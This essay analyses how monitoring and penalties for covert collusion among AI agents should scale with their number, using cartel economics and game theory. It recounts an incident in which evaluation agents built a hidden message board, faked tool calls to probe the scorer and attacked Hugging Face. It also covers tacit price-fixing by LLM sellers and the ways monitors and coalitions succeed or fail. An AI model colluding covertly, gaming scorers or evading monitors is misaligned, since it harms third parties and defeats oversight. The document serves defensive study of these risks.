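# How monitoring and penalties for covert collusion should scale with the number of AI agents

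## What has to scale when many AI agents could collude?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and reads the result. Companies run hundreds or thousands of such agents, sometimes all for one organisation and sometimes for rivals in the same market. These agents can work together, and some of what they do together may harm the people they work for, or outsiders, without anyone noticing. Cartels are the human counterpart, and the usual remedies against them (audits, fines and amnesty for a member who confesses) carry over to software at least in outline. But even if we know how much auditing and how large a fine are enough for ten agents, there is no complete answer yet to how much ten thousand need.

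In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, intending to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board inside a shared software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

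OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. An internal team nevertheless noticed message-board activity in late May. On June 27, an alert about network scanning led responders to an earlier version of the board, but on-call staff advised that nobody had to stop the run, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. When the agents' traffic knocked the repository out of service on July 4, the leaders responsible for the response did not yet know about the board or understand what it meant. The alert that opened the case came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI claims in retrospect that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, but Wijk and colleagues did not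 check this claim because the safeguards were outside the scope of their inquiry.

### Covert collusion, useful coordination, tacit collusion

Covert collusion is coordination among agents that harms their principals or third parties and stays hidden from the monitor. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The monitor, which can be a person, a statistical test or another model, watches the agents and raises alarms.

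Definitions of collusion differ on whether it requires secrecy or intent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) says agents collude when they secretly work together against the rules or aims of a system's designer. Foxabbott and colleagues, whose definition is discussed in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), require neither secret agreement nor intention, because the victim suffers either way. The 2026 paper objects that this leaves out communication, which colluding agents must have, whether explicit or implicit. Intent is easier to drop from the definition, but secrecy seems worth keeping when the question is about detection, because overseers don't have to search for a coalition that operates in the open and only have to decide what to do about it.

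The July incident fits this definition, with a reservation. The agents harmed a third party through an unapproved channel, and one agent's reasoning described the repository as a "covert mailbox among agents". About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked tool calls, all small tests. But the concealment the researchers saw was aimed at the automated scorer, and OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to get past human reviewers. Much of the secrecy arose because no monitor was reading.

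Useful coordination can look much like collusion from the outside. OpenAI trains its models to launch subagents, divide a task among them and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. Agents are meant to share findings through that tool, but doing so on the message board was a breach. A monitor that only counts messages between agents will therefore flag a lot of legitimate work.

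Agents can collude tacitly, without exchanging messages, by reacting to one another's actions and settling on behaviour that suits them jointly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit channel between them. By contrast, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated vending business in February 2026 in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents. Anyone reading the agents' messages could have caught that proposal, whereas the petrol stations' algorithms had no messages to read, so the evidence was in the prices.

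Competition law often tolerates tacit collusion among humans. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) attributes this tolerance to the assumption that such collusion is difficult and unstable, and argues that the assumption does not hold for AI agents. The paper also notes the opposing view that the collusion seen so far is an artefact of stylised experiments and may not last in markets with many firms or fast-changing conditions. This objection depends partly on numbers, so it matters what is being counted.

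### What "the number of agents" can mean

The population, n, is every agent that a monitor is responsible for. In OpenAI's case, n was tens of thousands, because any of those agents might have found the board, and it can be narrowed to 1,200 only in hindsight. The coalition, k, is the group within the population that secretly coordinates. It was about 700 if only the attack counts as collusion, and 1,200 if unapproved communication counts too. k also grew during July 11, when participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a working way in.

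Collusion is a relation between agents, so a monitor may have to examine pairs, of which there are n(n − 1)/2. It may have to consider groups as well. If any subset with at least two members could be the coalition, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 candidates. These counts part company quickly:

| Population n | Pairs | Possible coalitions of exactly five | Possible coalitions of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 252 | 1,013 |
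| 100 | 4,950 | about 75 million | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 8.3 trillion | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

Ten times as many agents means ten times as many records to read and roughly a hundred times as many pairs to compare. The number of possible groups, in the last column, is already too large for any computer to check at n = 100, so every workable monitor has to skip most groups. Even comparing pairs becomes a burden at the scale of the July evaluations, which involved "tens of thousands" of agents. A low reading of that phrase, 20,000 agents, gives about 200 million pairs.

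The number of principals also matters. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no common authority. The 700 attackers had a single principal, which could read all their logs and shut all of them down. A thousand pricing agents working for a thousand sellers may have the same n and the same k, but no seller can read the others' logs. The sellers may also not want to know about collusion, because in a market it usually benefits the organisations that deploy the colluding agents, at consumers' expense.

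Counting agents can also overstate how many of them are independent. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one research model. For some statistical purposes, the relevant count is the effective number of independent agents, which is how many fully independent agents would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition for deterrence in 1968, in an analysis of crime. Let exposure, p, be the probability that the monitor detects a coalition within a given period. Let the sanction, S, be the loss that a member of a detected coalition suffers (a fine, a lost deposit, restricted tools, removal), and let g be what the member gains by colluding. Collusion does not pay if

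p × S > g.

If collusion gains 100 and has a 5% chance of being detected, the sanction has to exceed 100 / 0.05 = 2,000. If detection also takes back the gain, the threshold falls to 1,900. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) likewise gives the purpose of sanctions as pushing the expected payoff of collusion below that of compliance.

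The number of agents, n, and the size of the coalition, k, affect the inequality only indirectly. If the monitoring staff is fixed, exposure falls as n grows because the staff see less of each agent. A larger coalition may increase exposure by leaving more traces, but it may also increase the gain by getting more done.

The condition assumes that each member weighs its own expected gain against its own expected loss, and the July incident raises two problems for that assumption. First, agents had worked out the correct answers early on but kept going for a gain that didn't exist, because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by the wrong route, which OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked. So g has to be the gain an agent expects, even when it differs from the real one. Second, some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task in order to send information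 back to the group, and recruiters picked candidates with little budget remaining, telling one that it had no score left to lose. A sanction of 2,000 won't deter an agent with nothing at stake, and even a real loss may not deter an agent that puts the group's success above its own.

Checking pairs of agents also produces many more false alarms than checking agents one at a time. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent agents, pairs or groups that a monitor flags. At a rate of 1%, a monitor flags about ten innocent agents if it judges 1,000 agents individually, but about 5,000 innocent pairs if it judges every pair. Suppose five of the 1,000 agents collude, forming ten pairs. If the monitor catches nine of these pairs, an investigator would have to find them among about 5,000 false flags. If each flag took half an hour to clear, which is the time OpenAI now allows its responders on the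 most severe alerts, clearing them all would take about 2,500 hours.

Wrongful sanctions also weaken deterrence. If an innocent agent faces the sanction with probability f, complying no longer guarantees avoiding it, and the condition for deterrence becomes (p − f) × S > g. In the example, f = 1% raises the required sanction from 2,000 to 2,500, and f = 4% raises it to 10,000. A monitor that lowers its threshold for flagging agents as the population grows may raise p and still deter less, if f rises faster.

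Sanctions come late, which weakens their effect on agents that discount future losses. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next period relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a loss ten periods away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of its face value, so the sanction of 2,000 has to grow to about 5,700 to have the same effect. A more patient agent, with a higher δ, fears a late sanction more but also has more reason to maintain a profitable coalition. At δ = 0.9, a gain of 100 in this and every later period is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 to the agent today.

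A software agent's discount factor can fall to zero. A large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped running early on July 12, a week before the alert that opened the investigation, so no later penalty could affect those runs. Reid and colleagues go further and say that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents, because their identities are transient. Penalties on the principal remain possible, which is another reason to count principals separately.

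### The parts of a scheme that can grow

The most obvious thing to scale is observation, meaning which agents and channels the monitor covers and how much of the record it keeps. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. Under such a rule, the amount of text to read grows at least in proportion to n, and faster if agents also talk more in larger groups.

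In testing, a monitor decides whether the record gives grounds for suspicion. Per-agent monitoring judges each agent on its own record, so it needs n judgements for n agents. Pooled monitoring combines evidence from several agents before judging any of them. Pooling is hard to avoid when collusion is tacit, because a single agent's prices may look innocent. Reid and colleagues recommend watching a whole market for synchronised price moves. The numbers of pairs and groups in the table become a practical problem at this stage, whichever detector a monitor uses.

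Investigation is harder to expand, because someone has to establish what happened. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, though that sum also paid for work on the message board. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT‑5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that these agents had misled them. Automating an investigation therefore adds more agents to monitor.

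Sanctions are comparatively easy to raise on paper, but someone still has to apply them. On June 27, OpenAI's alert worked and the responders traced the activity to the improvised board, but the run continued. In Becker's terms, the sanction, S, was zero, and no increase in exposure makes up for that.

The remaining part is the reward for reporting. Leniency gives the first coalition member to report a reduced sanction or a payment. Its advantage as coalitions grow is that every recruit is also a possible informant. There is some evidence that agents report without a reward. The Indian Express describes a Google DeepMind experiment from September 2026 in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures and shared a permitted message board. A method of cheating spread through the group, and other agents used the same channels to audit the fraudulent proofs and file complaints. Refusing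 to take part achieves less than reporting. Some agents left OpenAI's board, but each departure removed only one member from the coalition, whereas a report to the staff could have exposed all of it.

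## Is collusion harder to sustain in a larger group?

A coalition can collapse even without monitoring, because its members may cheat on one another. Economists have studied this mostly in cartels, and they usually think larger cartels are more fragile. They give several reasons, but some of these matter less for software than for firms.

### How patient the members have to be

Suppose n firms sell an identical product and every buyer goes to the cheapest one. If all the firms charge the monopoly price, they share the monopoly profit M, and each earns M/n per period. A firm that undercuts the others by a cent takes the whole market and earns almost M, but only once, because the others respond by selling at cost for ever, which leaves nobody any profit. Staying loyal is worth M/n now and in every later period, or (M/n)/(1 − δ) in today's terms, where δ is the discount factor. That is at least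 as good as cheating if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and a hundred need 0.99. The prize for cheating stays at M however many firms there are, while the reward for loyalty shrinks with every firm that joins. (All the firms in this market belong to the cartel, so the population n and the coalition k are the same number.)

A discount factor of 0.99 is easier to reach when periods are shorter. Firms that discount the future at 5% a year have a discount factor of about 0.95 if they can change prices only once a year, and the formula then allows a cartel of up to 21. If they reprice daily, a firm that cheats gets one day of extra profit before the price war starts, and the limit rises to about 7,500 firms. Hourly repricing raises it to roughly 180,000. Pricing software can react at least that fast, so impatience alone is a weak safeguard against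 a large cartel of agents.

The formula also depends on the all-or-nothing market. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) point to standard models of markets with few sellers in which a larger group needs less patience to sustain collusion. They see no general theoretical relationship between group size and the minimum discount factor.

### Spotting the cheat

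So far we have assumed that every firm sees a price cut as soon as it happens. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that cartel members cut prices in secret, and that these cuts are harder to spot when the cartel has many members. Suppose a cheating firm takes 30 customers from its rivals. With two firms in the market, the only rival loses all 30 and can guess why, but with 31 firms, each rival loses one customer, which could happen in any week.

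Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, work out the effect for two sellers when a rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ. Applied to the n-firm market above, their formula becomes

δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ρ).

Ten firms that notice every cut need a discount factor of 0.9, as before. If they notice one cut in ten, they need about 0.99. If Stigler is right, ρ also falls as n grows, so adding firms raises the required discount factor both directly and by lowering ρ.

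Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study how much information a large group needs to sustain any kind of cooperation, such as a cartel's high price. If members never make mistakes, a single yes-or-no signal per period ("did anyone cheat?") can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because each member knows that cheating once will change the signal. But if each member slips up by accident 1% of the time, the signal is still "no" in about 90% of periods for a group of ten, but only about once in 23,000 periods for a group of 1,000. In the larger group, cheating therefore makes practically no difference to the signal.

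Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how informative a signal is by its channel capacity, a quantity from information theory. Let X be the list of what every member did in a period, and Y the signal that everybody sees. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The channel capacity, C, is the highest mutual information that any behavior by the members could produce. A yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most one bit.

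Their impossibility theorem puts a ceiling on how much temptation members can resist. In any equilibrium, the gain that an average member forgoes by not doing what is best for itself right now is at most

√( δ/(1 − δ) × C/n ) × κ × u,

where u is the range of possible payoffs in one period and κ is a constant that depends on how often members err. When the discount rate, 1 − δ, is much larger than C/n, the information available per member, the ceiling is close to zero and members simply act for themselves.

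This ceiling is loose as a practical threshold. With a yes-or-no signal, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 10% error rate, it falls below the full range of payoffs only when the group has more than about 8,800 members, and below a tenth of the range only above about 880,000. The theorem is therefore much more useful for showing how the requirement grows with n than for predicting the size at which a particular cartel will break down.

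How C changes as n grows depends heavily on the kind of signal. If members see only a total, such as the market price or the group's combined output, C stays roughly constant, so members have to be more patient, with 1/(1 − δ) growing in proportion to n. If they see a separate record for each member, as with the ratings on eBay or Airbnb, C grows along with n, so the information per member stays the same and this obstacle to collusion in a large group disappears.

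Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that the theorem is nearly tight. Under random auditing, each member's conduct becomes public in each period with a probability of about C/n. Cooperation is then possible once (1 − δ) × n × log n / C is close to zero. For a given level of patience, the amount of information that suffices grows like n log n, slightly faster than the group itself. When a group grows from 100 to 10,000 members, n rises a hundredfold and n log n two hundredfold. Once every member is audited in every period, audits can't provide any more information, so a growing group needs slightly more patient members.

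This positive result requires a cap on what one member can gain by cheating, and price-setting firms may not satisfy it. If the market grows in proportion to the number of firms, so does the gain from undercutting all of them, and the result fails. If the market stays the same size, the result is empty for large n because there is too little profit per firm to sustain. The impossibility theorem also requires members to err independently of one another. If they err together in blocks of up to K members, the theorem holds only with K × C in place of C, and if the whole group errs together, the formula no longer depends on n. Agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistakes at the same time.

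### Punishing everyone or only the cheat

The price war behind the 1 − 1/n condition punishes the loyal firms along with the cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that such collective punishment works very badly in large groups. If a large group abandons cooperation whenever too many members appear to have cheated, one member's conduct almost never decides whether this happens, so the threat hardly affects anyone's choice. Collective punishment can work only if 1/(1 − δ), roughly the number of periods members look ahead, grows exponentially with n. That holds even if everyone sees every action perfectly, as long as members sometimes make mistakes. When firms sometimes misprice by accident, the 1 − 1/n condition therefore greatly understates how patient the members of a large cartel must be.

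Large cartels that endure punish individual members who break the rules. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which organises more than 7,000 producers and covers over 90% of Canadian production. It monitors its members' sales, and those who break its rules can face searches, impounded syrup, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. But this cartel has the government's approval, so it can inspect and punish openly. A covert coalition would have to monitor and punish its members without attracting attention.

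A different theorem reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how much influence each member has on what the others see. Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, show that this fails when no single player can noticeably change the signals. They measure influence with differential privacy, which computer scientists devised to limit what a published statistic can reveal about any one person. A signal satisfies it with parameters ε and γ if a change in one player's action alters the probability of any observation by at most a factor of e^ε, plus or minus γ. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, no player in equilibrium then forgoes an immediate gain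 larger than

δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

In the proof, only fear of punishment stops a player from taking that gain. If the others see almost the same thing whether or not the player takes it, they will punish almost equally often in both cases, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter the player. One example in the paper is a market in which firms choose how much to produce and see only the price, which also moves with random demand. As more firms enter, each has less influence on the price, and the scope for collusion shrinks.

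Sampling has the same effect. Suppose that in each period agents see only the actions of 50 randomly chosen members out of 10,000, so ε is 0 and γ is 50/10,000, or 0.005. At δ = 0.9, no agent will forgo more than 0.045, which leaves little room for collusion. At δ = 0.99, however, the limit is about 0.5, which rules out very little. Patient agents can use a weak signal because they have so much future profit at stake.

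These results mean that records kept for a monitor can also help the colluders. A public log of each agent's prices or bids lets the monitor look for suspicious patterns, but it also lets a cartel identify a member that breaks the agreement and punish that member alone. A monitor that needs individual records should therefore keep them from the agents and publish only totals, preferably with noise added. Pai and colleagues note that further processing doesn't weaken differential privacy, so agents can't recover the individual records through cleverer analysis of the published figures. But they can learn more by combining several sources, because each member's influence adds up across signals.

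Whether a third party holds the records also matters. Sugaya and Wolitzky's ceiling depends on how precise the signal is, and it is the same if only a mediator sees the signal and privately advises each member. Sellers that can't see one another's data may still collude through a shared pricing service that has all of it. Keppo and colleagues connect their results to the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, a case about pricing algorithms that used competitors' non-public information.

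### What people do in groups of two to nine

A cartel can be sustainable on paper and still never form, because nobody wants to be the only one charging the high price. Martínez-Martínez and Normann designed an experiment to isolate this problem. Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. In the basic version, each player earned at a rate of 14 points if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. These four payoffs were the same for groups of two, three, four, six and nine, so the minimum discount factor was 0.5 at every size. (It was two-thirds in a version with a larger reward for defecting.)

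In an experiment with 142 participants, Martínez-Martínez and Normann found that the average cooperation rate fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. About half the participants could only cooperate or defect. Each session had 21 games that lasted a minute on average, and players could switch at any moment. Groups of four or more almost never had all their members cooperating at once. Cooperation rates rose between the first seven games and the last seven by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in trios, but larger groups didn't improve. Huck, Normann and Oechssler had used the phrase "two are few and four are many" in 2004 to sum up a similar pattern in experiments where firms chose quantities.

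Since the minimum discount factor didn't change, Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the others will do. Cooperating pays off only if everyone else cooperates too. If a player thinks each of the others will do so with probability one half, the chance that they all will is 1 in 2 in a pair and 1 in 256 in a group of nine. On this assumption, the discount factor at which cooperation becomes the safer bet rises from 0.67 for two players to 0.80 for three, 0.89 for four and 0.996 for nine. The discount factor in the experiment was about 0.998, higher than any of these, and cooperation still collapsed. This measure of strategic uncertainty therefore predicts the right direction but understates how hard it is to cooperate in larger groups.

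The evidence is mixed. In public-goods experiments, where players pay into a common pot, larger groups sometimes contribute more. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite an experiment with 1,110 participants in groups of 10, 40 and 100 that found a positive effect of group size. Each contribution in these games typically benefits every member, so its total value can grow with the group. Such games may be a better model than a cartel for agents that pool discoveries, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

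Participants who could choose any level of cooperation between none and full cooperated much less than those with only two options. Software that sets prices has a similarly fine-grained choice. But in similar experiments that Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe, Boczoń and colleagues found that players who could communicate overcame some of the uncertainty. The jump in participation on July 11, after one agent confirmed a working way in, looks like an example of this, although those agents weren't risking a loss to one another as a lone cooperator does.

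### Two to five language-model sellers

Keppo and colleagues ran the closest available test with AI agents. Each seller in their simulated market was a copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open-weight reasoning model from early 2025. Each round, a seller received a prompt with its production cost ($1), its discount factor (0.95), its earlier plan and up to 100 rounds of history, including the other sellers' prices. It then set a price, explained it and wrote a plan for later rounds. The sellers didn't know how demand worked and couldn't exchange messages, so any collusion had to be tacit.

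A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest one for 100 consecutive rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. There were ten runs for each market size. Pairs of sellers with a discount factor of 0 also settled, at the competitive price of $1.47, so settled prices alone don't prove collusion, and the test is whether patient sellers settled at a higher price.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47, as reported | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers | Distance covered from competitive to best joint price | Rounds until prices settled |
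|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% | 73% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% | 42% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% | 26% | not within 1,000 |

Keppo and colleagues measure every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, and their demand formula puts it at about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The fourth and fifth columns are calculated from these lower prices, and the decline looks gentler there. Four sellers raised prices about as far above their competitive level as two did. Prices never settled with five sellers, so their figure is the average of the lowest price in round 1,000, but even that was 15% above the competitive level. Five sellers may have needed more time, since prices took more than twice as long to settle with four sellers as with three.

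The decline seems to have the same cause as in the larger groups of people, who had difficulty settling on a price and trusting the others to hold it. The sellers' written reasons are consistent with this. Trios wrote about keeping in line with competitors' prices, and groups of five about not being undercut. Keppo and colleagues caution that such text doesn't establish how the model reached its decisions. Impatience can't explain the decline, because by the 1 − 1/n rule a discount factor of 0.95 is enough for 20 firms. The requirement is even lower in this market, where a seller that cheats doesn't win every customer. The demand formula gives a minimum of roughly 0.39 for two sellers at the best joint price and 0.62 for five.

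Three sellers charged more than two, which none of the theory above predicts. Demand explains 8 cents of the 20-cent gap. In the formula, a third seller attracts some buyers who would otherwise buy nothing, and this raises the price that maximises joint profit from $1.92 to $2.00. The other 12 cents arose because pairs stopped short of their best joint price, while trios reached theirs almost exactly, possibly because $2.00 is a round number and so is easy to agree on without talking. If so, the trios were partly lucky that the most profitable price for three sellers in this market was a round number, and three sellers might well charge less than two in a market with different costs. Keppo and colleagues didn't vary the costs or the demand in these runs, so the result for three sellers is weak evidence that collusion gets stronger before it gets weaker as groups grow.

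It is unclear how far these results generalise. Prices varied little between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between market sizes. But ten runs of one model with one prompt are closer to ten measurements of the same seller than to ten different markets. The model is also much weaker than the leading models of 2026, and a more capable one might quickly find a common price among five sellers. The largest market tested had only five sellers, so the results are weak evidence about markets with hundreds.

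### When the members differ

Real sellers won't all use the same model and instructions, and Keppo and colleagues tested several differences between sellers in two-seller markets. When one seller was patient and the other cared only about the current round, prices settled 10% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two patient sellers. When both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, prices settled 7% above the competitive level. The better-informed seller tried a higher price, got no response and switched to undercutting.

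The language model was also paired with Q-learning, an older kind of algorithm that learns the value of each price by trial and error. These pairs never settled within 1,000 rounds. Their prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 8% above it when it was still adapting. Similarly, in the field study of German petrol stations, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms.

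A difference in model size had almost no effect on the price. A 32-billion-parameter seller and a 14-billion-parameter seller reached prices 21% above the competitive level, although this took 458 rounds. The larger model held a steady price and the smaller one gradually followed it. Sellers evidently have to guess less about each other when one of them leads. This would help a large group more than a small one, but nobody has tested it with more than two sellers.

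When agents are diverse, a larger group is more likely to include one that is too impatient to collude. In Keppo and colleagues' model, collusion requires every member to be patient enough. If each seller independently has a 5% chance of being too impatient, both members of a pair are patient enough 90% of the time, but all the members of a group of 20 are patient enough only 36% of the time. Adding more copies of one model with the same prompt doesn't provide this protection against collusion.

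A smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, partly supports these findings. There were five runs per condition, all with two sellers, so they don't test the effect of group size. Two patient sellers priced 57% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 36% when the sellers differed in patience and 42% when they differed in data, a milder effect than in the DeepSeek runs. The patient pair's price of $2.31 was well above the best joint price of $1.92. By the demand formula, each seller earned only about 7% more than under competition, when it could have earned about 50% more. Collusion can therefore harm buyers while barely profiting sellers, so a monitor shouldn't assume that colluding agents will choose the most profitable price. Telling the patient pair to avoid collusion lowered its prices to about $1.04, close to cost, but a firm that profits from high prices has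 little reason to add such an instruction.

### Members with no reason to cheat

All of these models and experiments give each member a private reason to betray the others. The undercutting firm keeps the extra profit, and the lone defector earns 18 points while the rest lose out. Keppo and colleagues' threshold for two sellers that see each other's prices shows how much depends on this:

minimum δ = (profit from cheating − profit from colluding) / (profit from cheating − profit after punishment).

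If a member gains nothing by cheating, the numerator is zero and so is the minimum discount factor. Members then don't need to be patient or to watch and punish one another, so the problems that grow with n don't arise. They may still struggle to find a common plan, but a message board or a leader can help with that. Copies of a model that share a goal could come close to this case, and some of the agents in July gave up their own scores to inform the group. Adding members to such a coalition doesn't create an internal weakness that a monitor can rely on, so deterrence has to come from outside.

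## What detection rate and sanction deter a coalition as it grows?

A monitor can deter a coalition by catching it more often or punishing it more severely. Becker's condition gives the combinations of detection rate and sanction that deter a single agent. For a coalition, the calculation also depends on size, because having more members gives the monitor more chances to catch one of them and leaves each member a smaller share of the gain.

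### A prize divided among k members

*TEEBFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) combines these effects in a model of cloud providers that run trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that should hide data even from the machine's owner. The model assumes that an owner with physical access can break the seal. As a safeguard, a customer can split a secret among several providers so that only a majority of them can reconstruct it. The model gives the conditions under which a majority would profit from reconstructing the secret without the customer's knowledge.

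Suppose the monitor detects each member with probability q in a given period, independently of the others. A coalition of k members escapes only if all of them do, which has a probability of (1 − q)ᵏ, so its exposure is

p = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If the coalition escapes, its members share a prize W equally. If the monitor detects any of them, nobody gets the prize and every member pays a sanction F (the S of Becker's condition). When all the others take part, a member has nothing to gain by joining once F × p is at least (W/k) × (1 − p). The smallest sanction that deters is therefore

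F = (W/k) × (1 − q)ᵏ / (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ).

The sanction needed to deter each member is that member's share of the prize multiplied by the coalition's odds of escaping. If q is 5%, the prize is 100, and detection takes back the gain, as in the earlier example, the sanction must be 1,900 for a lone agent, 463 for each member of a pair, and only 15 for each member of a group of ten.

### When a larger coalition needs a larger sanction

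The next table applies the formula under different assumptions about the prize and exposure. These are illustrative calculations, not results from Shamis and colleagues' paper.

| Members k | Exposure at q = 5% | F at q = 5%, prize of 100 in total | F at q = 5%, prize of 50 per member | F at 10% exposure, prize of 100 in total | F at 10% exposure, prize of 50 per member | F at 10% exposure, prize of 25 × k per member |
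|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 463 | 463 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 5 | 23% | 68 | 171 | 180 | 450 | 1,125 |
| 10 | 40% | 15 | 75 | 90 | 450 | 2,250 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.17 | 4.2 | 18 | 450 | 11,250 |

With a fixed prize and independent detection, the sanction F needed to deter a small coalition is roughly W/(q × k²). Doubling the membership cuts this sanction to about a quarter, because smaller shares and greater exposure each roughly halve it. If each additional member adds 50 to the prize, the shares no longer shrink and the required sanction falls more slowly.

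In the last three columns, exposure stays at 10% however many members join. This could happen if the coalition has a single weak point, such as a hidden channel that the monitor either reads or doesn't. In July, OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running, so hundreds of extra attackers did not increase the group's exposure to them. If each of the 700 attackers had faced an independent 1% chance of detection, the group's exposure would have been 99.9%.

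When exposure stays flat, the required sanction depends only on each member's gain. It falls if the members divide a fixed prize and stays level if the prize grows in proportion to the group. It rises if each member gains more from a larger group, which is plausible for agents that pool discoveries. If detection is independent, however, the required sanction falls even when each member's gain grows in proportion to the group's size. At q = 5%, a gain of 25 × k per member requires sanctions of 463, 428, 373 and 104 at the four sizes in the table.

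The required sanction rises with coalition size k only when the gain per member grows proportionally faster than the odds of detection, p/(1 − p). A larger coalition could assign some members to hide the traces of the rest. If that halved the probability of detection from 10% to 5%, the sanction would have to rise from 9 to 19 times each member's gain. The probability of detection can also fall because the monitor has more agents to watch, in which case the sanction has to rise even for coalitions that haven't grown.

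The sanction has to deter the smallest coalition that can do the damage, so a large population does not by itself justify light sanctions, even though the sanctions in the columns fall as coalitions grow. If two agents can take the whole prize, the sanction has to deter a pair. A system's designers have some control over that minimum size. If an action needs the approval of five agents instead of two, so that colluders have to recruit all five, the required sanction in the first scenario falls from 463 to 68 with no improvement in detection.

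Sanctions often have a ceiling, because an agent or its principal can only lose so much. With a ceiling of 100, a prize of 100 and q at 5%, the maximum sanction deters coalitions of five or more but not groups of two, three or four. For the same prize and ceiling, the formula gives a minimum q of about 18% for a pair, 3.6% for five members and 0.04% for fifty. Extra detection effort is therefore most useful against small coalitions, as long as members of the larger ones don't share a blind spot.

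### Starting a coalition and finishing the job

The formula is conservative because it gives the sanction needed to deter members who are certain that everyone else will join. An agent that expects nobody else to join would stay out anyway, since joining would carry a risk and bring no gain. Shamis and colleagues argue that if providers have slightly different information about their prospects, they will still collude whenever doing so would benefit all of them together.

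That conclusion seems too pessimistic. Economists call these models global games, and the usual result is that an undecided player acts as if every possible number of other joiners were equally likely. Suppose a coalition needs three of five providers, the prize is 100 and q is 5%. The formula gives a required sanction of 200, but a provider with those beliefs would stay out at about 138.

There is a problem in the other direction, because recruitment itself exposes the members. In Shamis and colleagues' model, an attempt puts all but one of the needed members at risk before anything has happened, and carrying out the plan adds only the last member's share of the risk. Once the members have run the earlier risk, the sanction that would make them stop is

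F = (W/k) × (1 − q)/q.

For ten members, a prize of 100 and q = 5%, the sanction needed for deterrence rises from 15 to 190 once everybody has been recruited. A sanction of 50 would keep such a coalition from forming if its members thought ahead, but it would not stop one that had already recruited everybody. It is therefore especially valuable to catch coalitions while they are recruiting and to exempt members who pull out in time from the sanction, which gives them a reason to leave.

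### The members with the least to lose

So far every member has faced the same sanction. If sanctions differ, a coalition will recruit the agents that would lose the least. Shamis and colleagues prove that a profitable coalition of a given size exists only if the coalition of that size with the lowest sanctions is profitable, and that whether a coalition holds together depends on its most reluctant member. Raising the average sanction may achieve nothing if the increase falls on agents that the coalition would not recruit.

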